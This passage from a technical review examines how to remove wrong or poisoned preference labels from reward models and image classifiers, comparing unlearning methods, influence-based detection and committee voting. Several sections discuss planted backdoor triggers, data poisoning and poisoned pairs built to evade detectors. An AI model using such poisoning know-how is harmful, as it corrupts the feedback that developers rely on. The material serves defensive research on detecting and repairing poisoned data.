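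Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no training. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) measures each weight's importance to a set of examples by averaging its squared gradient over them. If a weight is much more important to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, SSD shrinks it in proportion to the ratio between the two. With the strength setting at 1, a weight 20 times as important to the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its size. If a linear reward model's margin of 2 depends entirely on that weight, the margin falls to 0.1.

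SSD can bring that margin close to zero but not past it. This is the right outcome for a planted trigger, which shouldn't affect the score at all, but it only partly repairs a reversed preference, where the margin has to change sign.

Scattered flips could make SSD shrink the wrong weights. Suppose 1% of labels are flipped at random and the reward model still ranks every pair correctly, by 2 points. The flipped pairs involve the same features as the rest, so no weight is specific to them. But they have much larger gradients, because the model's rankings contradict their labels. Squaring the gradients widens the gap, so every weight looks about 36 times as important to the forget set as to the whole dataset. Depending on its threshold, SSD might then shrink the entire model, even though the model never learned the errors.

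### Balancing forgetting and retention

Combining a forgetting objective with a retention objective requires choosing how much weight to give each. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, treat the two as parties to a negotiation and use a solution from the game theorist John Nash. At every step, MUNBa computes one gradient that would increase the loss on the forget set and one that would reduce it on the retain set. It scales both to the same length before adding them, so neither dominates.

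Their formula also fixes the length of the combined step at √2, whatever the angle between the two gradients. When the gradients point in almost opposite directions, 170 degrees apart, they nearly cancel, and the formula enlarges the remainder about eightfold. MUNBa can therefore take a full-sized step in a direction that barely helps either goal. Wu and Harandi prove that both losses fall at each step, but only if the learning rate adapts to the formula's weights.

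For a single wrong pair, the scaling cancels the factor 1 − sigmoid(d). The forgetting push is then as strong at d = 2 as at d = −4, which fixes ascent's slow start but removes any natural stopping point. Only the opposing gradient from the retain set can limit how far the margin moves. An obvious adaptation for preference data would be to train on the flipped label instead of using the forgetting objective. Training on the flipped label does have a stopping point, although the scaling would partly hide it.

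SCRUB, introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), uses distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher is the original model, and the student starts as an exact copy of it. Training alternates between the forget set, where it makes the student's predictions as different as possible from the teacher's, and the retain set, where it keeps them close to the teacher's and also trains on the labels. A few extra rounds on the retain set at the end repair any damage.

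A reward model produces scores, so to apply SCRUB a developer would first turn each margin into a probability with the sigmoid function. If the teacher's margin is 2 and the student's is d, the push on the student's margin is sigmoid(2) − sigmoid(d), downwards when d is below 2. At the start d equals 2, so the push is zero. It grows to 0.01 at d = 1.9, 0.38 at d = 0 and 0.86 at d = −4. If some other update raises the student's margin above 2, the push reverses and strengthens the error.

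So something else has to set the direction of the forgetting step, and this would usually be the retain set. If clean pairs contradict the error, training on them lowers the margin a little, and SCRUB then amplifies that change. For an isolated error that no clean pair contradicts, the direction is more or less accidental.

Staying close to the teacher on the retain set also has both benefits and drawbacks for error repair. Suppose careless annotators' labels trained the reward model to favour long answers. This bias affects its scores on clean pairs too, and SCRUB's retention objective preserves those scores. Training on the clean labels counteracts this, so the result depends on the relative weights of the two loss terms.

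SCRUB has an optional last stage for privacy, which restores an earlier saved version of the student if its error on the forget set has become suspiciously high. This stage is unnecessary for wrong preference labels because each pair has only two possible labels, so a model that disagrees with every wrong label has ranked all those pairs correctly.

### Removing pairs in a single calculation

For a linear reward model, one calculation can estimate the result of retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses it to delete examples from linear classifiers, and the Bradley-Terry loss has the same form as the loss in that paper.

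Training ends where the total gradient is zero. Call the summed gradient of the forget set G. Once those pairs are gone, the gradient of the remaining loss at the current weights is −G, so the weights are no longer at the lowest point. Newton's method finds the new lowest point approximately by treating the loss as a parabola. It needs the Hessian, H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The estimate is

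new weights = old weights + H⁻¹G.

For each pair, the gradient is −(1 − sigmoid(d))x, and the pair's contribution to the Hessian is sigmoid(d)(1 − sigmoid(d))xxᵀ. A penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of w adds λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. (Guo and colleagues let the penalty grow with the size of the dataset, which adds a small term to G.) The step is again ascent, with the same factor of 0.12 at d = 2, but it happens only once, and the curvature determines its size.

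There are two versions. The Newton step uses the Hessian of the retain set, while the influence function uses the Hessian of the full training set. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the influence function, an older tool from statistics, to modern machine learning. The developer can compute the full-set Hessian once and reuse it for any forget set, but it includes curvature from the pairs being removed.

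The table below compares the two on the A and B votes. Each row starts from 100 votes, with no penalty on the weights. The numbers are A's score minus B's, so a positive number means the model scores A higher.

| Votes for A and B | Wrong votes for B | Before repair | Influence estimate | Newton step | Exact deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
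| 30 and 70 | 50 | −0.85 | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 2 and 98 | 96 | −3.89 | −2.91 | 20.60 | 0.00 |

Both estimates are usable when a fifth of the votes are removed. When half are removed, the influence estimate still ranks the wrong answer higher, while the Newton step gets the order right but overshoots. The Newton step is useless when 96 votes are removed, because the remaining four leave the loss so flat at the old weights that the parabola's minimum is far from the loss's actual minimum.

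Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on five real datasets with models of the same type. They removed groups of similar examples making up 0.25% to 25% of the training data and compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order of importance, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but were often much too small. The Newton step was far closer to the retraining results in most cases. In a separate test on a language dataset, they retrained a model without the 35,000 examples written by the most prolific crowdworker, and its overall test performance got worse.

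They also show that when the removed examples are identical, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by one minus the forget set's share of the curvature in the direction of the step. The Newton step is therefore 1.25 times the influence estimate if the forget set supplies a fifth of that curvature, and 20 times the estimate if it supplies 95%.

A trigger is the extreme case, because the forget set supplies all the curvature except what comes from the penalty. With λ = 1 and 100 poisoned pairs that differ only in a trigger feature found nowhere else, training gives the trigger a weight of 3.36. The influence estimate reduces it only to 2.57. The Newton step reduces it to exactly zero, the same as retraining, because the only loss left in that direction is the penalty, which is exactly a parabola. So the Newton step is reliable when clean pairs cover a direction well or not at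 all, and unreliable when only a few cover it.

Taking a second Newton step makes the result more accurate. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies the same kind of model when the number of weights grows with the number of examples and the number of removals stays fixed. If the numbers of weights and examples both grow tenfold, the error after one Newton step shrinks by a factor of about 3, and the error after two steps by about 32.

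The same method can reverse labels instead of deleting them. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, subtract the loss on the wrong version of an example and add the loss on the corrected one. For a preference pair, the difference between the two losses is exactly d, so its slope is 1 at every margin. At d = 2, the estimated effect of reversing a label is therefore 8.4 times that of deleting it. Reversal also leaves the Hessian at the old weights unchanged, because the loss has the same curvature for a pair and its reverse, so the two versions of the shortcut become the same. In the table's first two rows, one step of reversal gives 1.24 and 1.53, and the exact answer is 1.39 in both. In the third row, reversal fails as badly as deletion does, giving 45 instead of 3.89.

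A real reward model is a neural network in which only the last layer is linear. The Hessian is easy to invert for that layer's few thousand weights, but not for the billions in the whole network. Repairing only the last layer doesn't undo any changes the wrong labels made to the features beneath it. Approximations exist for the whole network, but the theoretical guarantees no longer apply. Fan and colleagues found that the results on image classifiers varied widely with the method's settings.

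## How close do the shortcuts come when every wrong label is known?

On image classifiers, the best shortcuts usually come within a few percentage points of retraining if the developer has a complete list of the wrong labels. They fall further behind when most labels are random, and some leave a planted trigger working. Much of the evidence comes from one set of experiments, and one of its main results probably depends on an unfair comparison.

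### Five methods on four kinds of noise

João Lucas Pinto de Santana and Filipe Cordeiro ran those experiments for *Forget or Fine-tune?*. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training pictures in ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (the same number in a hundred), then trained ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, for 200 passes over the data. They tried to repair the trained classifiers with five methods, running each for ten passes: gradient ascent on the forget set, fine-tuning on the retain set, random relabelling, SalUn and MUNBa. Santana and Cordeiro had planted the errors themselves, so the forget set contained exactly the wrongly labelled pictures. They ran each experiment three times and tested the classifiers on 10,000 correctly labelled pictures.

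They also used Food-101N, a dataset of about 310,000 photographs of dishes in 101 categories. Roughly 20% of its labels are wrong, and these errors are real rather than simulated. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Random labels | SalUn | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric 40%, CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
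| Instance-dependent 40%, CIFAR-10 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Real errors, Food-101N | 71.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| Open-set 30%, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| Open-set 60%, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Symmetric 30% plus open-set 30%, CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 81.5 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 75.6 |

Under asymmetric noise, fine-tuning recovered almost nine tenths of the accuracy that retraining did. This is the case where fine-tuning should work, because the retain set still contains many correctly labelled cats to counteract the ones labelled as dogs. Gradient ascent barely changed the accuracy, reaching 89.5%. It ran at a very low learning rate on labels the classifier had already learned, where its updates are smallest.

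Relabelling did best on instance-dependent noise. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, random relabelling and SalUn tied with retraining, whose scores varied by about 2.5 points between runs. On CIFAR-100 at 50% noise, random relabelling scored 63.9%, about three points below retraining, but was about 13 times faster, taking 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. Santana and Cordeiro report a speedup of roughly twenty times, which is the ratio of the number of passes through the data. The difference in time is smaller because each relabelling pass covers the whole dataset, while each retraining pass covers only the half that remains.

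They suggest that relabelling does well here because it breaks up systematic mistakes that retain-set training leaves in place. Their results give this little support, because relabelling's lead over fine-tuning was only slightly larger when the errors depended on the picture than when they were symmetric. At 50% noise, the leads were 1.2 and 1.0 points on CIFAR-10, and 1.3 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. A simpler explanation is that relabelling got more training. With half the data in the forget set, ten passes of relabelling show the classifier twice as many pictures as ten passes of fine-tuning.

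Symmetric noise was harder to repair as the rate rose. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, relabelling and SalUn all scored about 92% at 20% noise, 88% to 89% at 50%, and 76% to 77% at 80%. MUNBa scored highest at 80% noise, with 79.7%. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, the difference between MUNBa and fine-tuning was within the variation between runs.

Retraining uses only the correctly labelled pictures, so its score should depend mainly on how many of them remain. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022), a paper on training with less data, provides a rough benchmark. A classifier trained on all of clean CIFAR-10 scored about 95.3%, compared with 93.4% for a random half of the pictures and 88.0% for a random fifth. Compared with these scores, the shortcuts fall four or five points short at 50% symmetric noise. At 80%, MUNBa falls about eight points short and the others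 eleven or twelve. The training recipes differ, so a one-point difference means little, but the gap clearly widens with more noise. A network can memorise random labels individually over 200 passes, and ten more passes seem to leave much of that memorisation in place.

Fine-tuning may work better at high noise than these results show. At 80% noise, its retain set held only 10,000 pictures, and ten passes took 15 seconds, compared with 45 for relabelling. Fine-tuning still scored slightly higher than relabelling on CIFAR-10 and four points higher on CIFAR-100. A developer with 45 seconds could fine-tune for longer, which the experiments didn't try.

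On Food-101N, the best shortcut was random relabelling, which scored 1.1 points below retraining and took 41 minutes instead of 422. The wrong labels had lowered the score by only 2.9 points, so relabelling recovered about 62% of the loss. The other methods recovered 50% to 54%, except ascent, which recovered nothing. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of the four methods that helped, which span a third of a point, is meaningless, but the tenfold saving in time isn't in doubt.

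### Did retraining really do worse than leaving the errors in?

In the open-set experiments, some of the training pictures came from CIFAR-100 and carried arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels. Retraining scored below the unrepaired classifier, with 91.0% against 95.1% at 60% noise. Gradient ascent was the best method at 30% noise because it barely changed the classifier. Santana and Cordeiro conclude that the retrained model is a poor target for this kind of noise. They reason that the CIFAR-100 pictures still help the network learn useful features, and that retraining suffers from the smaller dataset.

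The 95.1% is hard to believe for a classifier trained on this noise. The benchmark comes from *EvidentialMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020), which replaced some CIFAR-10 pictures with outside ones. At 60% noise, only 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures are genuine. *EvidentialMix* tested four methods built for noisy labels, and when the outside pictures came from CIFAR-100, none did better than 92.9% at 30% noise or 90.6% at 60%. An ordinary classifier with no protection against noise should not beat them all by several points. It should also do worse at 60% noise than at 30%, yet it scored 95.11% both times. ResNet-18 scores almost the same, 95.23%, when trained on the full, clean dataset, according to *Zero-Shot Coreset Selection via Iterative Subspace Sampling* (2024).

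The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. Outside pictures replaced genuine ones according to the methods section, but according to the results section they were added, and every CIFAR-10 picture kept its correct label. If the results section is right, the unrepaired classifier was trained on all 50,000 genuine pictures, while the retrained scores look like those of a classifier trained on only 35,000 or 20,000. The difference in scores would then mostly reflect the amount of genuine data rather than the effect of the outside pictures.

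Having fewer pictures to train on explains most of the drop in accuracy. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, discarding 30% of clean CIFAR-10 at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and the midpoint between its results for 50% and 70% suggests a drop of about 3.1 points at 60%. The corresponding drops from retraining in the open-set experiments were 1.3 and 4.1 points. Shorter training could account for the remainder. Santana and Cordeiro trained for 200 passes regardless of dataset size, so the number of weight updates fell from about 39,000 for the full set to about 16,000 for 20,000 pictures. A run with the same number of updates would show how much this matters.

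Neither explanation accounts for the last row of the table. When the noise was half symmetric and half open-set, retraining had the same 20,000 correctly labelled pictures and the same number of updates as with 60% open-set noise, but it scored 75.6% instead of 91.0%. In the coreset experiments, a random tenth of the data was enough for 79.0%. Fine-tuning on this retain set also lowered the classifier's score from 89.3% to 81.5%. Something was probably wrong with the retain set, so this row is not evidence against retraining until someone repeats the experiment.

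Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, kept all of CIFAR-10 and added randomly labelled pictures from outside its ten categories. The harm to accuracy faded as they added more. When 40% of the original labels were also wrong, adding many outside pictures raised accuracy, apparently because memorising them slowed the memorising of the real errors. Wrongly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10's own categories always lowered accuracy.

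Outside pictures can do more harm when they replace genuine ones. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) reports that a smaller network's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 62.9% when CIFAR-100 pictures replaced 40% of the training set. In a version of that paper's own method, accuracy was 76.0% when training ignored the pictures the detector had flagged, and 74.5% when it used them at full weight. So outside pictures may do little harm when no genuine ones are missing, but these results give no good reason to keep them once a developer has found them.

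### Planted flips and triggers

Average test accuracy can miss poisoning altogether, so the methods need a separate test for it. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared about twenty unlearning methods on two attacks, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 and assuming that the developer had identified all the poisoned pictures. In the first attack, they swapped labels between pairs of categories, so that some airplanes were labelled as trucks and vice versa, for 2,500 pictures in one experiment and 5,000 in another. In the second, they put a four-by-four-pixel patch in the corner of 5,000 pictures and labelled them all as airplanes.

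SCRUB, SalUn and two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, called FCS and NIU, were among the best at undoing 2,500 swaps. SSD also undid the swaps but made the classifier less accurate. With the patch, SSD, SCRUB, SalUn and most of the others removed the trigger and kept accuracy high, but FCS and NIU left the trigger working. After FCS, the classifier still called 35% of patched test pictures airplanes, compared with about 10% after retraining, which is as low as the figure should go because a tenth of the test pictures are airplanes.

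SSD shrinks weights specific to the forget set, which fits its results. A model can have such weights for a patch that appears nowhere else, but it uses the same features for airplanes and trucks with swapped labels as for correctly labelled ones.

MUBox doesn't include plain fine-tuning, which did well against asymmetric noise. Plain fine-tuning should struggle to remove the trigger patch, since no clean picture contains it. But Li and colleagues included ℓ1-sparsity, which fine-tunes on the retain set with an added penalty on large weights, and it removed the trigger. The penalty shrinks any weight that isn't needed to fit the clean pictures, so a developer worried about triggers could add one to an ordinary fine-tune with almost no extra computation.

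The methods' rankings changed even within one attack. With 2,500 swapped labels, ℓ1-sparsity restored test accuracy, but the classifier kept giving the poisoned pictures their wrong labels, whereas with 5,000, ℓ1-sparsity had the best balance of any method. Li and colleagues used each method's published settings, so some of the failures may be due to poor tuning.

A repaired classifier can still be useful if it labels new pictures of airplanes and trucks correctly, even if it still gets the poisoned training pictures wrong. A trigger that survives the repair is worse because it can cause errors on new pictures. Santana and Cordeiro measured only ordinary test accuracy, and their noise contained no triggers, so their ranking can't be assumed to hold for poisoning.

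### Repair without a list of wrong labels

*SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a repair that doesn't need the forget set. The method, scaled activation projection, picks the 1,000 training pictures on which the classifier has the lowest loss and assumes their labels are correct. It runs these pictures through the network, records the signals entering each layer, and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which those signals vary. It then changes the layer's weights to shrink the minor directions, where the network is more likely to have stored its exceptions, and leave the main ones almost untouched.

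One setting, α, controls the cut-off. If a direction accounts for a share s of the variation, SAP multiplies it by

αs / ((α − 1)s + 1).

Kodge and colleagues found that α = 30,000 worked well across their synthetic tests. At that setting, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength, one that accounts for 1/30,000 keeps half, and one that accounts for a millionth keeps 3%.

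On CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric noise, SAP raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean images gave 85.2%, SCRUB 83.8% and SSD 79.5%. Retraining gave 92.5%, so SAP closed a bit less than half of the gap. On Clothing1M, a large dataset with real labelling errors, SAP also improved a vision transformer from 69.1% to 71.4%. Vision transformers are image models of the same general type as today's language models.

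In these tests, the rival methods used only small samples of clean and wrong labels, which is why fine-tuning did much worse than it did for Santana and Cordeiro. They fine-tuned on all 40,000 correctly labelled pictures at 20% noise and reached 92.1%. The noise rates differ slightly, but the amount of clean data used in the repair seems to matter more than the choice of method. A developer who knows every wrong label also has all the clean data, so they have little reason to use SAP.

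SAP's reliance on low loss would also be a weakness for reward models. Low loss means that the model gives the label a high probability, and a model can do this for wrong labels if they follow a simple pattern. If careless annotators have trained a reward model to favour long answers, the pairs with the lowest loss will include many where the longer answer won for no good reason, and SAP would then protect that bias.

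Tuning can use up the time that a shortcut saves. Kodge and colleagues needed about 675 trial runs to find good settings for SCRUB and 16 for SAP. Li and colleagues found that SCRUB took 3% as long as retraining, and at that rate 675 trials would take as long as retraining about 20 times. Santana and Cordeiro avoided this by using the same settings everywhere, which makes their results for fine-tuning and relabelling more useful in practice.

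### What should carry over to preference pairs?

Fine-tuning on the retain set is the method most likely to carry over from images to preference data, because clean preference pairs can contradict an error just as clean images do. If some annotators favoured long answers and most of the others didn't, training on the others' labels should lower the inflated scores for long answers. The weakness of gradient ascent should carry over too, since it follows from the shape of the loss.

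The CIFAR-10 results for heavy symmetric noise have no counterpart in preference data. With ten categories and 80% noise, the correct label is still the most common, since 20% of airplanes keep it and about 9% get each wrong label. A preference has only two possible labels, so 80% noise makes most labels wrong, and a developer who knew that could flip every label. MUNBa's lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a reason to choose it for a reward model.

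Relabelling should work better on preference pairs than it did on CIFAR-10, because the developer can usually supply the right label instead of a random one. Correcting the labels also improves retraining, since the corrected pairs stay in the dataset. Retraining suffered in the open-set experiments because the training set shrank, but here that would be a problem only for pairs that have no right label.

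A smaller dataset should also hurt a reward model less than it hurt Santana and Cordeiro's image classifiers, which had to learn what an edge or a wheel looks like from the training pictures alone. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so the preference pairs mostly teach it which qualities to reward.

The starting point also affects how much time the shortcuts save. Ten passes of repair take far less time than 200 passes of training, but developers usually train a reward model for a single pass, so ten passes over the retain set would take about ten times as long as retraining. To save time, a shortcut for a reward model has to work in a fraction of one pass. Some of the picture experiments tested very brief repairs. SAP updates the weights only once, and the fastest method that Li and colleagues timed took less than 0.01% of the retraining time. But Santana and Cordeiro's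 results for fine-tuning and relabelling all come from ten passes. On the other hand, a model trained for a single pass should have less memorised error to undo.

Even if the shortcuts work as well as they do on pictures, the difference between them and retraining will be hard to measure. CIFAR-10's test labels are almost all correct, while held-out preference labels contain errors of their own. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random and the reward model orders a share a of the pairs correctly, then

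measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a.

With e = 0.25, measured differences in accuracy are half their real size, so the half-point gap between fine-tuning and retraining under asymmetric noise would shrink to a quarter of a point. Wu's test set for HH-RLHF has 8,552 pairs, and at that size the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about half a point. Scoring both models on the same pairs reduces the error in the comparison, but probably not enough to detect a quarter-point gap.

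Systematic errors are a worse problem because the test set can contain the same errors. If the annotators who favoured long answers also labelled the test set, a successful repair will lower the measured accuracy. The developer therefore needs a small set of carefully checked pairs of the affected kind. If the developer suspects a trigger, the set needs pairs that contain it.

Finally, the forget set in the main comparison contained no correct labels flagged by mistake. Santana and Cordeiro list the effect of such mistakes as untested, and for preference data it could decide which method is best. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 pairs and 700 of them are wrong. Leaving out all 1,000 loses 300 good labels but does no other damage. Flipping them all corrects 700 labels and makes 300 wrong. That is still a net gain if the 300 are a random mixture, but if they are mostly correct labels favoring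 short answers, flipping them teaches the reward model to prefer long ones.

Taking into account how likely each flagged label is to be wrong may work better than either. The detector in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* also flagged some correctly labelled pictures, often ones near the boundary between two categories, which teach a classifier a lot. Weighting each flagged picture by the estimated chance that it was correctly labelled gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for ignoring them all. The equivalent for a preference pair is to train on a label between 0 and 1. If the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the label is wrong, the pair gets a target of 0.7 for the other answer. If the label was in fact right, this does much less harm than flipping it.

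## How are wrong preference labels found?

Santana and Cordeiro had an exact forget set because they planted the errors themselves. A developer with a suspicious reward model has to build the forget set first, and any mistakes in it carry over into the repair. A detector's quality is described by its discovery rate, the share of corrupted labels it finds, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good labels it flags by mistake. Most labels are usually good, so even a modest false-alarm rate can fill the forget set with good labels. If 5% of 100,000 labels are wrong, a detector with an 80% discovery rate and a 20% false-alarm rate flags 4,000 wrong labels and 19,000 good ones.

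### Scoring each pair by its influence

The influence formula, which estimates the effect of deleting a pair, can also rank pairs by how suspicious they are. The developer collects a small validation set with trusted labels and estimates how much each training pair raises the loss on it. Take a linear reward model, a training pair with feature difference x and margin d, and a trusted pair with feature difference v and margin m. The score is

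score = −(1 − sigmoid(m)) × (1 − sigmoid(d)) × (v · H⁻¹x).

The score is positive, meaning harmful, when the training pair pushes the model toward the opposite preference from the trusted pair. The factor 1 − sigmoid(d), which slows gradient ascent on well-learned errors, can also give low scores to the errors the model has learned most thoroughly, which are the ones that most need repair.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence scores on reward models built from Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer won. In a second experiment they reversed 4.17% in favour of sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The trusted set for the first experiment contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the set for the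 second contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic answer had won.

The table compares influence with three simpler detectors. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random reversed pair above a random untouched one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns give the false-alarm rate at a discovery rate of 80%.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | False alarms, length | False alarms, sycophancy |
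| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Distance from the average trusted pair | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% | 76% |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 | 70% | 77% |

Influence is clearly the best of the four methods, but when it finds 80% of the planted errors, only about one in seven of the labels it flags is a planted length error, and about one in sixteen is a planted sycophancy error. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to pick the more helpful answer. At the same false-alarm rate, influence found 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o did, and 14.8 points more of the sycophancy errors. A current model might well do better than GPT-4o, which is now old.

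The results depend heavily on the choice of trusted set. When Min and colleagues used trusted pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC for length errors fell from 0.800 to 0.202, which is worse than chance. Influence finds pairs that disagree with the trusted set, so a bias in the trusted set makes training labels with the same bias look helpful. A developer also has to suspect a particular bias before choosing pairs that oppose it. A developer who suspects a length bias could instead flag every pair in which the longer answer won. That would give an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70 here, depending on how often the shorter answer won in the original labels, which is better than every detector in the table except influence.

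The trusted set can be small, since performance levelled off at around 50 to 100 pairs, but it has to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for detecting length errors was only 0.620.

Min and colleagues then looked for real errors in HH-RLHF. Four annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. In the length experiment, they disagreed with 47 of the suspicious labels and 13 of the random ones. In the sycophancy experiment, which used a different part of the dataset, they disagreed with 55 and 33. Some of the "false alarms" in the tests with planted errors were therefore probably real errors. But by their judgments, flipping all 100 of the most suspicious labels in the length experiment would correct 47 and spoil 38, and the other 15 pairs were ties.

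There is little evidence that this detection leads to a better reward model. Min and colleagues flipped the most suspicious labels, the same number as they had corrupted, and retrained. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on the test pairs where the shorter answer had won, but they had used these same pairs to choose which labels to flip. On the remaining pairs, where the longer answer had won, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 40.8%. Weighted by the size of the two groups, total accuracy went from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The model trained on the original labels also scored 49%, whereas Baumgärtner and colleagues got about 72% on HH-RLHF. Something was wrong with these reward models or with the way the paper measured them, so the result is little help in judging whether the repair would improve a working model. The sycophancy models did better than chance, and the same repair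 raised their total accuracy from 64% to 65%, a difference of four pairs.

### Pruning without a list of planted errors

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used influence scores to find suspicious pairs in TL;DR, OpenAI's dataset of human preferences between summaries. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, 100 trusted pairs and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They removed the 10% of pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained the model from its original starting point. Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

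Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of the training and trusted pairs. It was better at finding helpful examples. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% ranked highest by influence left accuracy at about 56%. For harmful examples, gradient similarity did no better than random deletion. They suggest that finding harmful examples depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian measures. That may be right, but random variation could explain much of the gap. Both methods ranked largely the same examples as worst, so deleting either list should have had similar effects.

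The experiment also left out the posts that the summaries described, to save computation. Without the post, a reward model can't distinguish an accurate summary from an invented one, so a correct label may appear arbitrary. Nobody knew which labels were wrong, so the experiment measures whether deletion helps but can't give a discovery rate.

### Asking other models

A developer can also compare the labels with scores from models trained on other data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways to clean preference data. Two methods use GPT-4o to score both answers. Six others either train eight reward models on the dataset itself and average their margins, or take a vote among six public reward models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping only prompts that involve several topics or tasks. Most methods come in two versions,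 one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels.

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
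| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Own reward models, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs whose labels a majority of the public reward models voted against gave the highest score on all four datasets, though the gain on UltraFeedback was small. Removing beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping should be better when a label is known to be wrong and one answer really is better, but many flagged pairs didn't meet those conditions. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with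 no product data. Neither label is much use on such a pair. Some of the other flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

I doubt that these gains mainly measure how well each method finds wrong labels. Training on only the 6,000 most complex prompts, which were chosen without using the labels, beat training on the full HH-RLHF dataset of 160,800 pairs. Without a random-deletion control, we can't tell how much of a gain comes from having less data. The unanimous vote's results are also hard to explain. It removes only pairs that the majority vote also removes, and these should be the surest errors. Yet removing only them cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score to about half, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. A policy trained on data selected by reward models should also score well on another reward model, whether or not people would prefer its responses. Yeh and Li acknowledge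 that they can't measure discovery or false-alarm rates without known errors. They also scored policies rather than repaired reward models.

A committee should be good at catching errors that its members don't share, such as misclicks, a software fault or one team's misreading of a guideline. It will miss a bias toward length or flattery if the public reward models share that bias. Disagreement with the labels also depends on subject matter. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model often scored the rejected answer higher in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, but less often in a code dataset, where missing features and syntax errors make the better answer more obvious.

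An attacker can choose poisoned pairs that look plausible. In tests on preference data for image generators, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) found that detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Random flagging would catch about 5% of poisoned pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

### Looking inside the reward model

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's internal features to search for suspicious pairs. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity with a few active features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 16,384. People can often describe such a feature in words, such as "promotes harmful or discriminatory content".

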